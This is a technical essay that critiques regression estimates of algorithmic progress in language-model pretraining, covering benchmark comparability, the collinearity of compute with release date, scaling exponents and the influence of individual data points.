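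Removing the entire effect of longer contexts would be too strict, because researchers had to invent faster ways of handling long texts before models could use them. Ho and colleagues regard longer contexts as an important kind of algorithmic progress. But longer contexts also take extra computation, which the approximation 6 × N × D leaves out, so some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from uncounted compute. The calculation is rough, and its wide range makes context length one of the more serious uncertainties about comparability.

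| Difference between papers | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent in progress | Likely effect on the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-word vocabulary | About 30% lower | 3.4 years, once | Too fast |
| Undoing the benchmark's preprocessing | About 10% lower | 1 year, once | Mostly noise, too fast if the practice spread |
| Adapting to the test text | Sometimes about 10% lower | 1 year, once | Mostly noise, too fast if the practice spread |
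| Longer stride | About 10% higher | 0.9 years lost | Too slow |
| Longer context | 10–60% of the yearly gain | 0.1–0.6 years, every year | Too fast, unless it counts as progress |
| Wikipedia and other high-quality text in pretraining | 32% lower (8.27 to 5.59) | 3.7 years, once | Too fast for tests on Wikipedia text |

### The training text matters as much as the tokenizer

The last row of the table comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained three models with the same design and 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 GB of text from a different source. The sources were the Pile, their mixture of 22 collections, which include Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and computer code; CC-100, a filtered collection of web pages; and raw pages from the web archive Common Crawl. The researchers removed passages that overlapped with the tests.

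| Training text | WikiText (perplexity) | LAMBADA (perplexity) | The Pile's test text (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5.59 | 12.78 | 0.94 |
| CC-100 | 8.27 | 11.78 | 1.33 |
| Raw Common Crawl | 11.75 | 19.84 | 1.13 |

Lower is better in every column, and the three sources rank differently on each test. LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. Assuming progress of 10% a year, replacing CC-100 with the Pile improves the WikiText score by the equivalent of 3.7 years of progress but worsens the LAMBADA score by the equivalent of 0.8 years.

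Ho and colleagues describe this replacement as the inclusion of Wikipedia and other high-quality data. Wikipedia makes up only 1.5% of the Pile, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from Wikipedia. A good score on one sample of Wikipedia also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The model trained on CC-100 beats the one trained on raw Common Crawl on WikiText, but does worse on the Wikipedia articles in the Pile's test text (1.18 bits per byte against 1.03). Differences in formatting might explain this, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

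Better training data are an efficiency gain that the regression is meant to include, but the measured size of the gain depends on the test. An estimate based on WikiText will show a large gain from data that suit encyclopedia articles and understate the gain from data that improve a model's performance on code or mathematics.

Later experiments confirm that the relationship between losses on different texts depends heavily on the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared these losses across more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. When models had trained on the same data, those with equal loss on one text had nearly equal loss on another, even if their sizes and architectures differed. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially, while changing the tokenizer usually made little difference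 once loss was measured in bits per byte. Researchers can therefore correct for the unit of prediction if they know the number of tokens per byte, but there is no similar conversion for training data.

*DataMan* (2025), which compares ways of selecting documents for pretraining, gives an example. When the researchers chose the documents rated highest for accuracy instead of a random sample, perplexity fell from 10.29 to 9.84 on Wikipedia but rose from 13.82 to 16.42 on C4, a collection of web pages. The change looks like five months of progress when measured on Wikipedia, but a loss of about 20 months when measured on C4.

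Training text that resembles the test often helps, but a crude measure of resemblance can mislead. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the word frequencies in a training corpus matched those in a benchmark. For each of the ten benchmarks, the corpus with the closest match gave the highest accuracy. C4, an older corpus with a weaker reputation, beat two newer ones on two benchmarks because its vocabulary suited them better. Perplexity can behave differently from accuracy, however. In *DataMan*, selecting documents for their similarity to Wikipedia raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.29 to 23.91.

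Ho and colleagues expect differences in perplexity to broadly reflect real differences in capability. This is reasonable for the large differences between a 2013 model and a 2023 one, but less so for small differences between recent models. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) reports that average loss on held-out pretraining text predicted task performance much less accurately than loss on similar tasks did. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports only a slight correlation between training loss and the ability to handle long texts.

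*Byte Language Models* (2026) measures bits per byte on 18,523 documents from sources including WikiText-103, books, web pages, scientific papers and code. Scores like these share a unit, and a regression on them would depend much less on one kind of text. Older papers report only perplexity on one or two benchmarks, though, and most of the early models can no longer be tested.

### What the benchmark constants absorb

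The benchmark constants in equation 8 account for any difference that applies equally to all scores on a benchmark. Suppose every paper on Penn Treebank had used a tokenizer with 1.3 tokens per word. All the losses would be smaller by a factor of 1.3. Equation 8 has no irreducible loss, so subtracting ln 1.3 from both Penn Treebank constants would reproduce this change exactly without affecting the estimated rate of progress.

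The constants cannot correct for a scoring practice that spread over time. If papers before 2018 scored per word and later ones scored per sub-word, perplexity on the same benchmark would fall after 2018 even if the models had not improved. In the formula, only release date, model size and dataset size could account for the fall. Some of it would appear as progress, and some would probably appear as a benefit of scale, since the later models were also larger. The second effect would make progress look slower. The net bias could go either way, although overestimating the rate of progress seems more likely.

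Suppose models never improve, but halfway through the dataset's 11 years every paper adopts a practice that lowers perplexity by 30%, which lowers the loss by 0.357. If the papers are spread evenly over the 11 years, a straight line fitted to their losses would fall by 1.5 × 0.357/11, or 0.049, per year. That is nearly half of the yearly gain of 0.105 that Ho and colleagues measured.

The real effect must be smaller, because many later papers kept the benchmark's own vocabulary. If only a quarter of the later papers had switched vocabularies, the false trend would be about 12% of the measured one, and removing it would lengthen a doubling time of 6.1 months to about 6.9. This correction is small compared with the published interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, but the calculation ignores model size and weights all papers equally. If the papers that switched also had the largest models, they could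 have a disproportionate effect on the estimate.

Differences within a benchmark can also vary with the model. The smallest GPT-2 scored 29.41 on WikiText-2 and 37.50 on WikiText-103, which share a test set, while the largest scored 18.34 and 17.48. The gap in loss between the two benchmarks therefore shifted by 0.29 from the smallest model to the largest, equivalent to 2.8 years of progress. Because the gap changed direction, no single pair of constants can remove it for both models.

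### Two checks on the estimate

Ho and colleagues argue that a yearly reduction of 10% in perplexity is too large to come from changes in the average evaluation procedure. This is convincing for the trend as a whole, since a 10% annual reduction compounds to a 69% fall over 11 years, and no single change in the table comes close to that. But a bias that explained only half the yearly gain would still matter, because correcting for it would double the estimated doubling time. Ho and colleagues therefore also tested two of the differences directly.

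To test the effect of tokenization, *Estimating the Pretraining Efficiency of Language Models by Regression Across Published Models* adds a coefficient γ times the logarithm of the vocabulary size to equation 8. With this term, the median doubling time was 5.5 months, with a 90% interval of 2.6 to 11.8 months, compared with 6.1 months without it. The extended formula predicted held-out models about as well as the original.

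This test was very unlikely to find a problem, because most models on the same benchmark have vocabularies of similar size. Ho and colleagues give typical sizes of roughly 10,000 for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. (The WikiText-2 figure is probably too low, since *NAS-Bench-NLP* gives 33,278, but this doesn't affect the argument.) For most models, then, vocabulary size adds little information beyond which benchmark was used, and the benchmark constants already account for that. The estimate of γ therefore depends on the minority of models with unusual vocabularies.

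Vocabulary size is also a poor measure of the number of tokens per word, which is what needs correcting. Adopting BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries would triple the vocabulary on Penn Treebank and cut it to about a ninth on WikiText-103. On both benchmarks, the text would break into more tokens, which would tend to lower the perplexity per token. Yet a term with a single γ has to raise the predicted loss on one benchmark and lower it on the other. On Penn Treebank, Wang and colleagues found a lower perplexity with the larger vocabulary, the opposite of what a positive γ predicts.

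Ho and colleagues suggest that tokenization has little effect on their estimated doubling time because most papers used similar tokenizers on each benchmark. This is plausible, and their data on vocabularies support it. But the estimate would probably be about as stable even if a few papers with different tokenizers had distorted the trend. A more informative test would convert every score to word-level perplexity, or leave out the scores that cannot be converted.

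Ho and colleagues' other check concerns the training text, and two of their statements about it are hard to reconcile. In their list of differences between evaluations, they say that early models often trained only on the benchmark's own training set, while later ones generally pretrained on a larger dataset. They expect this difference to have a minor effect because most of their models are of the later kind. Yet when they classified all the models, they found that about 85% had trained on the benchmark's training set but not on its test set. About 2% had trained on neither, which leaves about 13% that had trained on both.

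The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can be pretrained on a large corpus and then trained further on the benchmark's training set. But for both to be true, more than 35% of all the models would need both kinds of training, since only 15% fall outside the 85% group. This is doubtful because more than half of the models are not transformers, and most of those are recurrent networks from the period when training on the benchmark alone was common. If nearly all the non-transformers were trained that way, models with larger pretraining corpora cannot be the majority. The classification is probably more reliable, because it is based on a count.

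In that case, it is wrong to argue that the effect is minor because most models had broad pretraining. Most scores may still be comparable with one another, but because the models trained on the benchmark's own text. The exceptions are more of a concern because they are probably not spread evenly over time. WikiText's test articles are ordinary Wikipedia pages, so a model whose pretraining corpus includes a full copy of Wikipedia has most likely seen them. Such a model can partly recall the test, which lowers its perplexity without making its training any more efficient. GPT-2 is an exception in the other direction. Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia documents from its training data to avoid this overlap, which probably worsened its WikiText score.

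Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to the 85% group alone and found a median doubling time of 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months. The trend did not slow down or disappear, which is evidence that it did not come mainly from models trained on the test data.

The group can still include both networks trained only on WikiText-103 and networks first pretrained on a far larger corpus, so the check doesn't isolate the benefit of broader pretraining. The coefficients also changed more than the doubling time. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the parameter penalty by only 3.5%, against 5.6% in the main fit. The interval runs from 1.7 to 12.6 months, so the check can rule out a very large bias but not one of two or three months.

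## Can the data separate later release from more compute?

Even if every score were comparable, the regression would have difficulty separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Newer language models usually have both, a problem statisticians call collinearity, and either could explain why they predict text better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 per year. Ho and colleagues list the correlation between better methods and more compute among the limitations of their study, and say it can make the two contributions hard to separate.

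### Two unknowns and one trend

A simplified regression shows the problem most clearly. Let C be training compute and Y the release year, and suppose that

ln L = a − γ ln C − δY

Here γ describes how much a larger training run lowers the loss, and δ describes how much one year of better methods lowers it when compute stays the same. Whitfill uses the same form, with dataset size in place of compute. One year of better methods has the same effect as raising ln C by δ/γ, so better methods alone double effective compute every (γ/δ) ln 2 years.

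Now suppose that compute grows at a steady rate g, so that ln C = c + gY. Substituting this into the formula gives

ln L = (a − γc) − (δ + γg)Y

The logarithm of the loss now falls along a straight line. Its slope, s = δ + γg, is easy to measure, but many different pairs of γ and δ produce the same slope. Rearranging gives the efficiency rate:

δ/γ = s/γ − g

Both s and g are known, so everything depends on γ, and the straight line contains no information about γ.

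In a made-up example, the log of the loss falls by 0.12 a year and compute quadruples every year, so g is ln 4, or 1.386. The table shows three values of γ that fit this trend equally well.

| γ | Yearly fall due to compute (γg) | Yearly fall due to methods (δ) | Share due to methods | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.078 | 65% | 14× | 3 months |
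| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.051 | 42% | 2.8× | 8 months |
| 0.07 | 0.097 | 0.023 | 19% | 1.4× | 25 months |

If γ were about 0.087, compute would explain the whole trend and methods would not have improved. Adding a thousand more models on the same line would make the estimate of the slope very precise but would still not determine γ.

A few more years of data might not help either, because growth in compute may itself cause progress in methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers find better methods mainly by running experiments, which take compute. In their model, efficiency ends up growing at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If that is roughly right, efficiency and training compute will keep rising together as long as companies expand their experiments and training runs at a steady pace.

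### How much variation around the trend helps

Real models don't lie exactly on a line, because in any given year some researchers train small models and others train large ones. We can estimate γ from the differences between these models' losses. A regression that includes release date estimates γ only from the variation in compute that release date doesn't predict. If that variation is small, the estimate will be imprecise.

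The variance inflation factor measures the loss of precision. With two explanatory variables it is

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between them, here between ln C and Y. It is the factor by which the correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of only 1.3, but 0.9 gives 5.3 and 0.99 gives 50. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* mentions a rule of thumb that a factor of 10 indicates a problem, and a stricter view that 3 can already be too high. These thresholds correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.82.

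To see what this means for a doubling time, suppose the made-up example has 200 models spread evenly over 11 years, the true γ is 0.05, and a typical model's loss is 10% away from the formula's prediction. The first column below shows how far a typical model's compute is above or below the trend for its date.

| Typical distance from the compute trend | Correlation with release date | Variance inflation factor | 90% interval for γ | Resulting doubling times |
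|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.99 | 41 | 0.033 to 0.067 | 3.7 to 20 months |
| Factor of 4 | 0.95 | 11 | 0.042 to 0.058 | 5.6 to 12 months |
| Factor of 10 | 0.89 | 4.7 | 0.045 to 0.055 | 6.5 to 10 months |

So a correlation of 0.89 has a limited effect on the estimates in a dataset of this size, provided that the formula is right and the errors are unrelated to compute. Ho and colleagues don't report the correlation in their data. The middle 80% of their models with known compute cover a 30,000-fold range. Growth of 4.1-fold per year would alone produce that range in a little over seven years, so we can't tell from the range how much compute varied among models of the same age.

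More models would narrow all of these intervals, but they wouldn't remove a systematic error. Whitfill shows algebraically that if developers with better methods also tend to use more data, or less, the resulting error in the exponent grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − ρ²). Even a slight tendency can therefore cause a large error when the correlation with release date is strong.

The intervals for the doubling time are also lopsided. In the first row, the interval for γ is symmetric around 0.05, but the interval for the doubling time extends 4.5 months below the central value of 8.2 and 12 months above it. This happens because the doubling time is a ratio of two uncertain coefficients whose errors push it in the same direction. A regression that overestimates γ has to underestimate δ to match the overall trend, which makes the numerator too large and the denominator too small.

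When the denominator could be zero, the interval may have no upper limit. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, explains that Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate them, gives finite limits only if the denominator is significantly different from zero. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem when they fitted their formula only to non-transformer models, which left them with about half of their data. The 90% interval for the doubling time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative doubling time means efficiency is falling, and a value near zero means it is changing extremely fast. No progress would be an infinite doubling time, which lies outside the interval even though very fast progress and very fast decline both lie inside it. Yearly rates are easier to interpret in such cases because no progress is a rate of zero.

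### What the fitted coefficients show

Both release-date coefficients in Ho and colleagues' preferred model are imprecise. The 90% interval is −0.032 to 0.017 for α_year and 0.017 to 0.082 for β_year. Ho and colleagues describe both as not significant at the 5% level. β_year is close to significant, with an estimate 1.7 standard errors above zero and a 90% interval that excludes zero.

The two coefficients are much more informative together because their errors tend to go in opposite directions. Their sum was positive in 94.9% of 1,000 bootstrap resamples. The parameter and data penalties are similar at the formula's reference point on WikiText-103 (about 2.5 and 2.2), so a positive sum means roughly that the loss falls from year to year for models of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

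This negative correlation is a milder problem than the one in the made-up example. It arises when models with more parameters also tend to have more training data, so the regression can't identify which penalty the better methods reduced. This hardly affects the estimate for total compute, because the doubling time depends on the sum of the two rates, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel. But errors in the exponents and the release-date coefficients don't cancel, because each rate is a ratio of the two.

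Four published versions of the model show both patterns. The last column is calculated directly from the coefficients.

| Version | α_year | α_param | β_year | β_data | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | −0.001 | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 6.6 months |
| Separate factor for transformers | −0.048 | 0.117 | 0.052 | 0.018 | 3.4 months |
| Allowance for similar models from the same paper | −0.052 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 3.2 months |
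| Training data counted with repeats | −0.090 | 0.168 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 2.5 months |

The lower α_year is, the higher β_year is. In addition, β_year is higher in the last three versions than in the preferred model while β_data is lower, so effective data grow more than twice as fast. Taken literally, the third version implies that effective data grew 20-fold every year while effective parameters shrank by 35%. Neither number is believable by itself. (For the last two versions, Ho and colleagues report bootstrap medians of 4.5 and 3.0 months.)

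The second version gives transformers a separate factor that lowers their loss, so its release-date coefficients should measure only the progress from everything else. That progress should be slower than progress with the transformer included, but the estimate is almost twice as fast. The intervals are wide, so the difference may well be chance. But if the estimated rate of the remaining progress can rise when one of the largest innovations is counted separately, the data don't constrain these coefficients very tightly.

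In cross-validation, formulas with no progress at all predict held-out models clearly worse than the preferred formula does. In the made-up example, a formula without progress would fit perfectly along the trend, so the real data must vary enough around the trend to count against such a formula. This is good evidence that methods did improve, but cross-validation doesn't show which penalty shrank.

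Cross-validation is weak evidence about how fast pretraining efficiency improved. It removes one model at a time from a dataset in which date and size are correlated, so the missing model usually resembles the others. Two formulas with quite different exponents can therefore predict it almost equally well. Their predictions would differ most for a large early model or a small recent one, and a few such models can have a lot of influence on the estimate.

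### The version with only compute

Specification 18, the compute-only formula that Ho and colleagues rejected, comes closest to the simplified formula. Its short doubling time of one to five months is closely tied to its tiny exponent of 0.004 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.012), because the doubling time is proportional to the exponent. With the same release-date coefficient, an exponent ten times larger would give a doubling time ten times longer.

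Besides objecting that this formula treats lopsided and balanced models alike, Ho and colleagues gave an algebraic reason for rejecting it. If both penalties have the same exponent α and the same constant, the reducible part of the loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is proportional to

1/N^α + 1/D^α = (N^α + D^α)/(ND)^α

The compute-only formula has the same denominator as the original formula but a constant numerator. The original numerator grows with model size, so the loss falls more slowly than it would under the compute-only formula with the same α. The regression therefore gives a smaller exponent.

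This explains the direction of the error but probably not its size. If N and D grow in proportion, the expression above shrinks as C^(−α/2), so the right exponent for compute is half of α. Halving the preferred model's exponents gives 0.042 and 0.015, both several times larger than 0.004. The lopsided models may account for much of the rest. A model with far too many parameters for its data uses a lot of compute for little benefit, which makes total compute a noisy predictor of loss. Noise in an explanatory variable pulls its coefficient towards zero, and a correlated variable, here release date, then picks up part of its effect.

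Specification 18's lowest error on held-out models is 0.0554, which is clearly worse than the preferred model's 0.0468 but better than the lowest errors of both specifications without progress. These published errors don't support Ho and colleagues' further claim that specification 18 predicted held-out models far worse than any other they considered.

The paper was still right to reject specification 18, because an exponent of 0.004 is not credible. But we know this from scaling experiments, not from the 200 or so models in the regression. Those experiments also give much higher exponents than the preferred model, specification 7, so anyone who uses them to rule out specification 18 has to consider whether they also count against specification 7.

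### Dividing the credit between scale and methods

Ho and colleagues' Shapley values, which attributed 5–40% of the improvement to algorithms and the rest to scaling, have the same weakness. Each calculation compares two models, such as a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-2 from 2019. Ho and colleagues put the older model's parameter count, amount of data and efficiency into the fitted formula, change them one at a time to the newer model's values, and average the effect of each change over every possible order.

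| From | To | More parameters | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-2 (2019) | 47.7% | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Gopher (2021) | 54.8% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network (2016) | GPT-3 (2021) | 69.9% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |

Across all twelve pairs of models, the share attributed to better use of data runs from 5.0% to 43.8%. The published range of 5–40% therefore reflects differences between pairs, not uncertainty about any one pair, because every calculation uses the same point estimates from the preferred model. Ho and colleagues say the shares are only illustrative for this reason.

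They leave out better use of parameters because its share is almost always zero, which follows from an α_year of −0.001. If they had used specification 9, which has no progress in the use of data and predicts slightly better, all the credit for algorithms would have gone to the use of parameters.

The division between scale and methods also depends on the exponents. In the simplified formula, the share due to methods is δ/(δ + γg), regardless of the order of the changes. The three rows of the first table give shares of 65%, 42% and 19% for exactly the same trend, so the trend line can't show whether methods or compute mattered more.

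Ho and colleagues regard the Shapley results as weak support for their other comparison, in which actual compute grew more than efficiency did. The support is weaker than it looks because the two calculations are equivalent under the simplified formula, where the share of effective compute growth that comes from methods is (δ/γ)/(δ/γ + g), which equals δ/(δ + γg). The full formula has two penalties, so the results can differ somewhat, but both calculations still rely on release-date coefficients and exponents estimated from the same models.

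### Taking the exponent from experiments

Researchers can try to measure the missing value, γ, separately by training models of different sizes with the same methods and seeing how much the extra compute helps. They can then put that value into δ/γ = s/γ − g. Release date isn't a variable in such an experiment, so its effect can't be confused with that of size.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did something close to this with existing models. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score and assumed that

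score = k ln C + b

The slope k plays the part of γ, and b measures the quality of a model's methods. They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the four models in each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With this slope, b rose by 0.297 per year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. (Benchmark scores also reflect training after pretraining, so this isn't quite the same quantity as the eight-month estimate.)

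The result depends heavily on which family supplies the slope:

| Source of the slope | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |

The last row doesn't hold methods constant, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains why its slope is probably too high. Later models had both more compute and better methods, so the slope of a line through all of them includes some of the effect of better methods. This makes the estimated efficiency gain too low. The Llama 3.1 slope is also suspicious, because it is much lower than the other two and nobody has found out why.

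Whitfill and colleagues used the same approach with a different measure of capability, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. They divided the yearly growth of this measure by a slope from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, then subtracted the growth of compute. This gave an efficiency gain of about 3.5× per year, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×. The upper limit is so high partly because they divided by an uncertain slope. They caution that two families may not represent other models, and one of the two had the suspicious slope in the other study.

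Even models with the same recipe may not give the right slope. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the Llama 3 models all trained on the same text, so the larger ones used their extra compute only for parameters. Most developers increase both parameters and training text. To correct for this, they replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The slopes for different families and benchmarks then agreed better, but the correction uses exponents from another set of experiments.

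Those experiments can have a collinearity problem of their own. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied what happens when researchers train every model with the same number of tokens per parameter, k. Then D = kN, and if the two exponents are equal, the scaling law becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

If the exponents are equal, the data determine the sum A + B/k^α but not A and B separately. The exponents are usually only close, but A and B are still very uncertain. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models and found that formulas fitted to a wider variety of ratios predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons. They also tested 24 published sets of training runs for sufficient variety, and 13 failed.

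This is a limited concern for estimating efficiency. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs passed the test easily, and a study that fails it can still measure how the loss falls when parameters and data grow together, which is most of what an estimate for total compute requires.

A more serious mistake would be to put an experimental exponent into a formula of a different form. With the refitted values for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum falls as compute to the power −0.18. But at Chinchilla's scale that part is 0.16 out of 1.97, so the total loss falls only as compute to the power of about −0.014. Neither the simplified formula nor Ho and colleagues' equation 8 includes an irreducible loss. Using 0.18 as γ in the made-up example would lead to the conclusion that methods got worse every year.

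Experiments that measure the same kind of exponent also disagree. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an exponent of 0.093 for compute, and cites 0.092 to 0.106 from another team and 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokenizer and data. If someone used 0.154 and found that efficiency doubles every 7.5 months while compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the same trend would give a doubling time of 3.0 months with 0.093. If they had found 7.5 months with 0.093, switching to 0.154 would give more than six years.

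Researchers would therefore need to measure the exponent on the same test texts, with comparable tokenizers and training data, before fixing it in Ho and colleagues' regression. They would also have to assume that one exponent holds for all the designs in the dataset, from the recurrent networks of 2012 to the transformers of 2023. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained both kinds at several sizes and found different exponents.

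## Which models decide the answer?

If every model's compute followed the usual growth over time, the regression could not separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs. The estimate therefore depends on models whose compute was unusual for their date. If there are only a few of those, one wrong score or odd training run could change the estimated doubling time by months.

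### Leverage and influence

A data point has high leverage when its explanatory variables are unusual, whatever its outcome. In a regression with one explanatory variable x, the leverage of point i is

h_i = 1/n + (x_i − x̄)²/Σ(x_j − x̄)²

where n is the number of points and x̄ is the average of x. With several variables, the combination matters. Many models came out in 2023 and many used 10¹⁸ FLOP, but a 2023 model that used 10¹⁸ FLOP may still be unusual.

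Leverage always lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the points add up to the number of coefficients. Course notes from UC Irvine call a point's leverage high if it is more than twice the average, and extremely high if it is more than three times the average. Ho and colleagues' preferred model has ten coefficients and about 200 data points, so the average is about 0.05 and the two thresholds are about 0.10 and 0.15. (Equation 8 is not linear, so these leverages would be approximations.)

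A high-leverage point changes the estimate only if its outcome departs from the trend in the other points. The notes give an example in which the slope is 4.93 with such a point and 5.12 without it, and describe the point as not influential. That description is reasonable if a 4% change in the slope is too small to matter, but the change is also about one standard error.

An outlier, in the terminology of Penn State's *11 Influential Points*, is a point whose outcome doesn't follow the general trend. It may have little influence if its explanatory variables are ordinary. Cook's distance combines the two properties to measure how far all the coefficients move when someone removes point i:

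D_i = e_i²/(p × s²) × h_i/(1 − h_i)²

Here e_i is the residual (the observed outcome minus the predicted one), p is the number of coefficients and s² is the estimated variance of the errors.

DFBETAS measures the change in a single coefficient. *Regression Diagnostics*, a set of course slides, defines it as

DFBETAS_j,i = (b_j − b_j(i))/se_(i)(b_j)

where b_j is the estimate of coefficient j from all the data and b_j(i) is the estimate without point i. The denominator is the coefficient's standard error, calculated with the error variance from the fit without point i. A value of 1 thus means that including the point raises the coefficient by one standard error.

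Leaving out each model in turn and recalculating the doubling time is more informative than either measure. The doubling time is a ratio of coefficients, and a model that raises the coefficient on release date often lowers the one on compute, so moderate changes in both can produce a large change in the doubling time.

### Old large models and new small ones

In the simplified formula ln L = a − γ ln C − δY, a model's effect on δ depends on how far its release date is from the date that its compute would suggest. To see this, first fit a line that predicts release year from the logarithm of compute. Let u_i be model i's actual release year minus the predicted one. The regression's estimate of δ is then exactly

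δ = −Σ(u_i × ln L_i)/Σu_i²

A model released exactly on the date predicted from its compute has u_i = 0, so its loss has no effect on δ. A new small model has a large positive u_i, and an old large model has a large negative one.

In a made-up example, five models come out one year apart, in years 0 to 4. From each model to the next, the log of compute rises by 1.4 (a factor of about four) and the log of the loss falls by 0.12. Because both changes are the same every year, any doubling time fits the five models exactly.

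We now add a sixth model, released in year 4 with the same compute as the year-0 model. Those two models differ only in their methods, so the gap between their log losses, divided by four, is δ. The trend then gives γ = (0.12 − δ)/1.4.

| Sixth model's log loss compared with year 0 | δ | γ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 lower | 0.030 | 0.064 | 18 months |
| 0.20 lower | 0.050 | 0.050 | 8 months |
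| 0.28 lower | 0.070 | 0.036 | 4 months |

The other five models are the same in every row. If the year-0 model has a perplexity of 55, the sixth model's perplexity is 35, 27 or 21. Changing one model's perplexity by about a quarter can therefore halve the doubling time or more than double it. A different vocabulary can change perplexity by more than that; Ho and colleagues cite a 30% drop.

The next table shows how much each model contributes to the estimate of δ.

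| Release year | Log of compute above year 0 | Year suggested by compute | u | Share of Σu² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 22.5% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 4 (sixth model) | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 62.5% |

The sixth model provides nearly two thirds of the usable variation in release date, and the year-3 model provides none. The sixth model's leverage is 1, the highest possible. According to Lockhart's *Diagnostics*, the variance of a residual is proportional to 1 minus the leverage, so this model's residual is zero whatever its score. A search for large residuals would therefore never find it.

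Real datasets have more than one such model, but perhaps not many. In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image recognition, one of the researchers says that more models with unusual amounts of compute and data for their year would help the analysis substantially. Training such models for the analysis would not fully solve the problem, because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale, and researchers have little incentive to make new methods work well on small budgets. The researcher expected this to bias the results towards overstating the contribution of compute and data. In the example, if a sixth model scored 0.12 below the year-0 model instead of 0.20 because its methods suited larger models, the doubling time would lengthen from 8 to 18 months.

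### Sparse years and missing transformers

Ho and colleagues list the scarcity of data before 2017 as a limitation of their study. Their data start in 2012, so the scarcity affects nearly half of the period. Suppose that 10 of 200 models came out in 2014 and the other 190 were spread evenly between the starts of 2017 and 2023. Those ten models would account for more than a third of the variation in release date. If they were as small as the compute trend predicts, much of that variation would be useless for the estimate, which would then depend even more on any early model that was unusually large.

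The thin early data may explain why Ho and colleagues found a pronounced change in the rate of progress only when they put the cutoff at the start of 2017. Moving the cutoff to 2018 only shifts the 2017 models into the earlier group, and moving it to 2016 only shifts the 2016 models into the later group. If progress had sped up sharply in 2017, these neighbouring cutoffs should have shown much of the same difference. It seems more likely that a few models from 2016 and 2017 largely determine the earlier rate, or that the difference is due to chance.

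This weakens another of Ho and colleagues' arguments. They doubt that progress slowed after the transformer arrived, partly because the estimated rate was slightly higher after the 2018 cutoff. But this comparison is poor evidence for or against a slowdown, because its result changes so much when one year's models move to the other side of the cutoff.

The fit without transformers gave a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months, which includes the possibility that efficiency fell. If transformers were no more informative than the other models, losing half of the sample would have widened the interval for the yearly rate by a factor of about 1.4, turning the preferred model's interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months into roughly 3 to 17 months. The actual interval was much wider, so the transformers must provide much more than their share of the information. This is plausible, since a dataset with both designs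 covers a wider range of dates and sizes. But it also means that the estimate relies heavily on comparisons between transformers and older networks, and on the assumption that one pair of exponents fits both.

### Several models from one paper

A family of models can also have a large combined influence, even if none of its members stands out. Ho and colleagues checked their limit of three models per paper by refitting the formula to every model, including the 14 from the OPT paper, and estimating how similar the errors are for models from the same paper.

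An ordinary regression assumes that all errors are independent. The alternative assumes that the errors of any two models from the same paper have a correlation ρ, and that errors from different papers are uncorrelated. Ho and colleagues chose the values of ρ and the other coefficients that made the observed losses most probable. Their estimate of ρ was typically about 0.45, so if one model in a paper does better than the formula predicts, the others tend to do so too.

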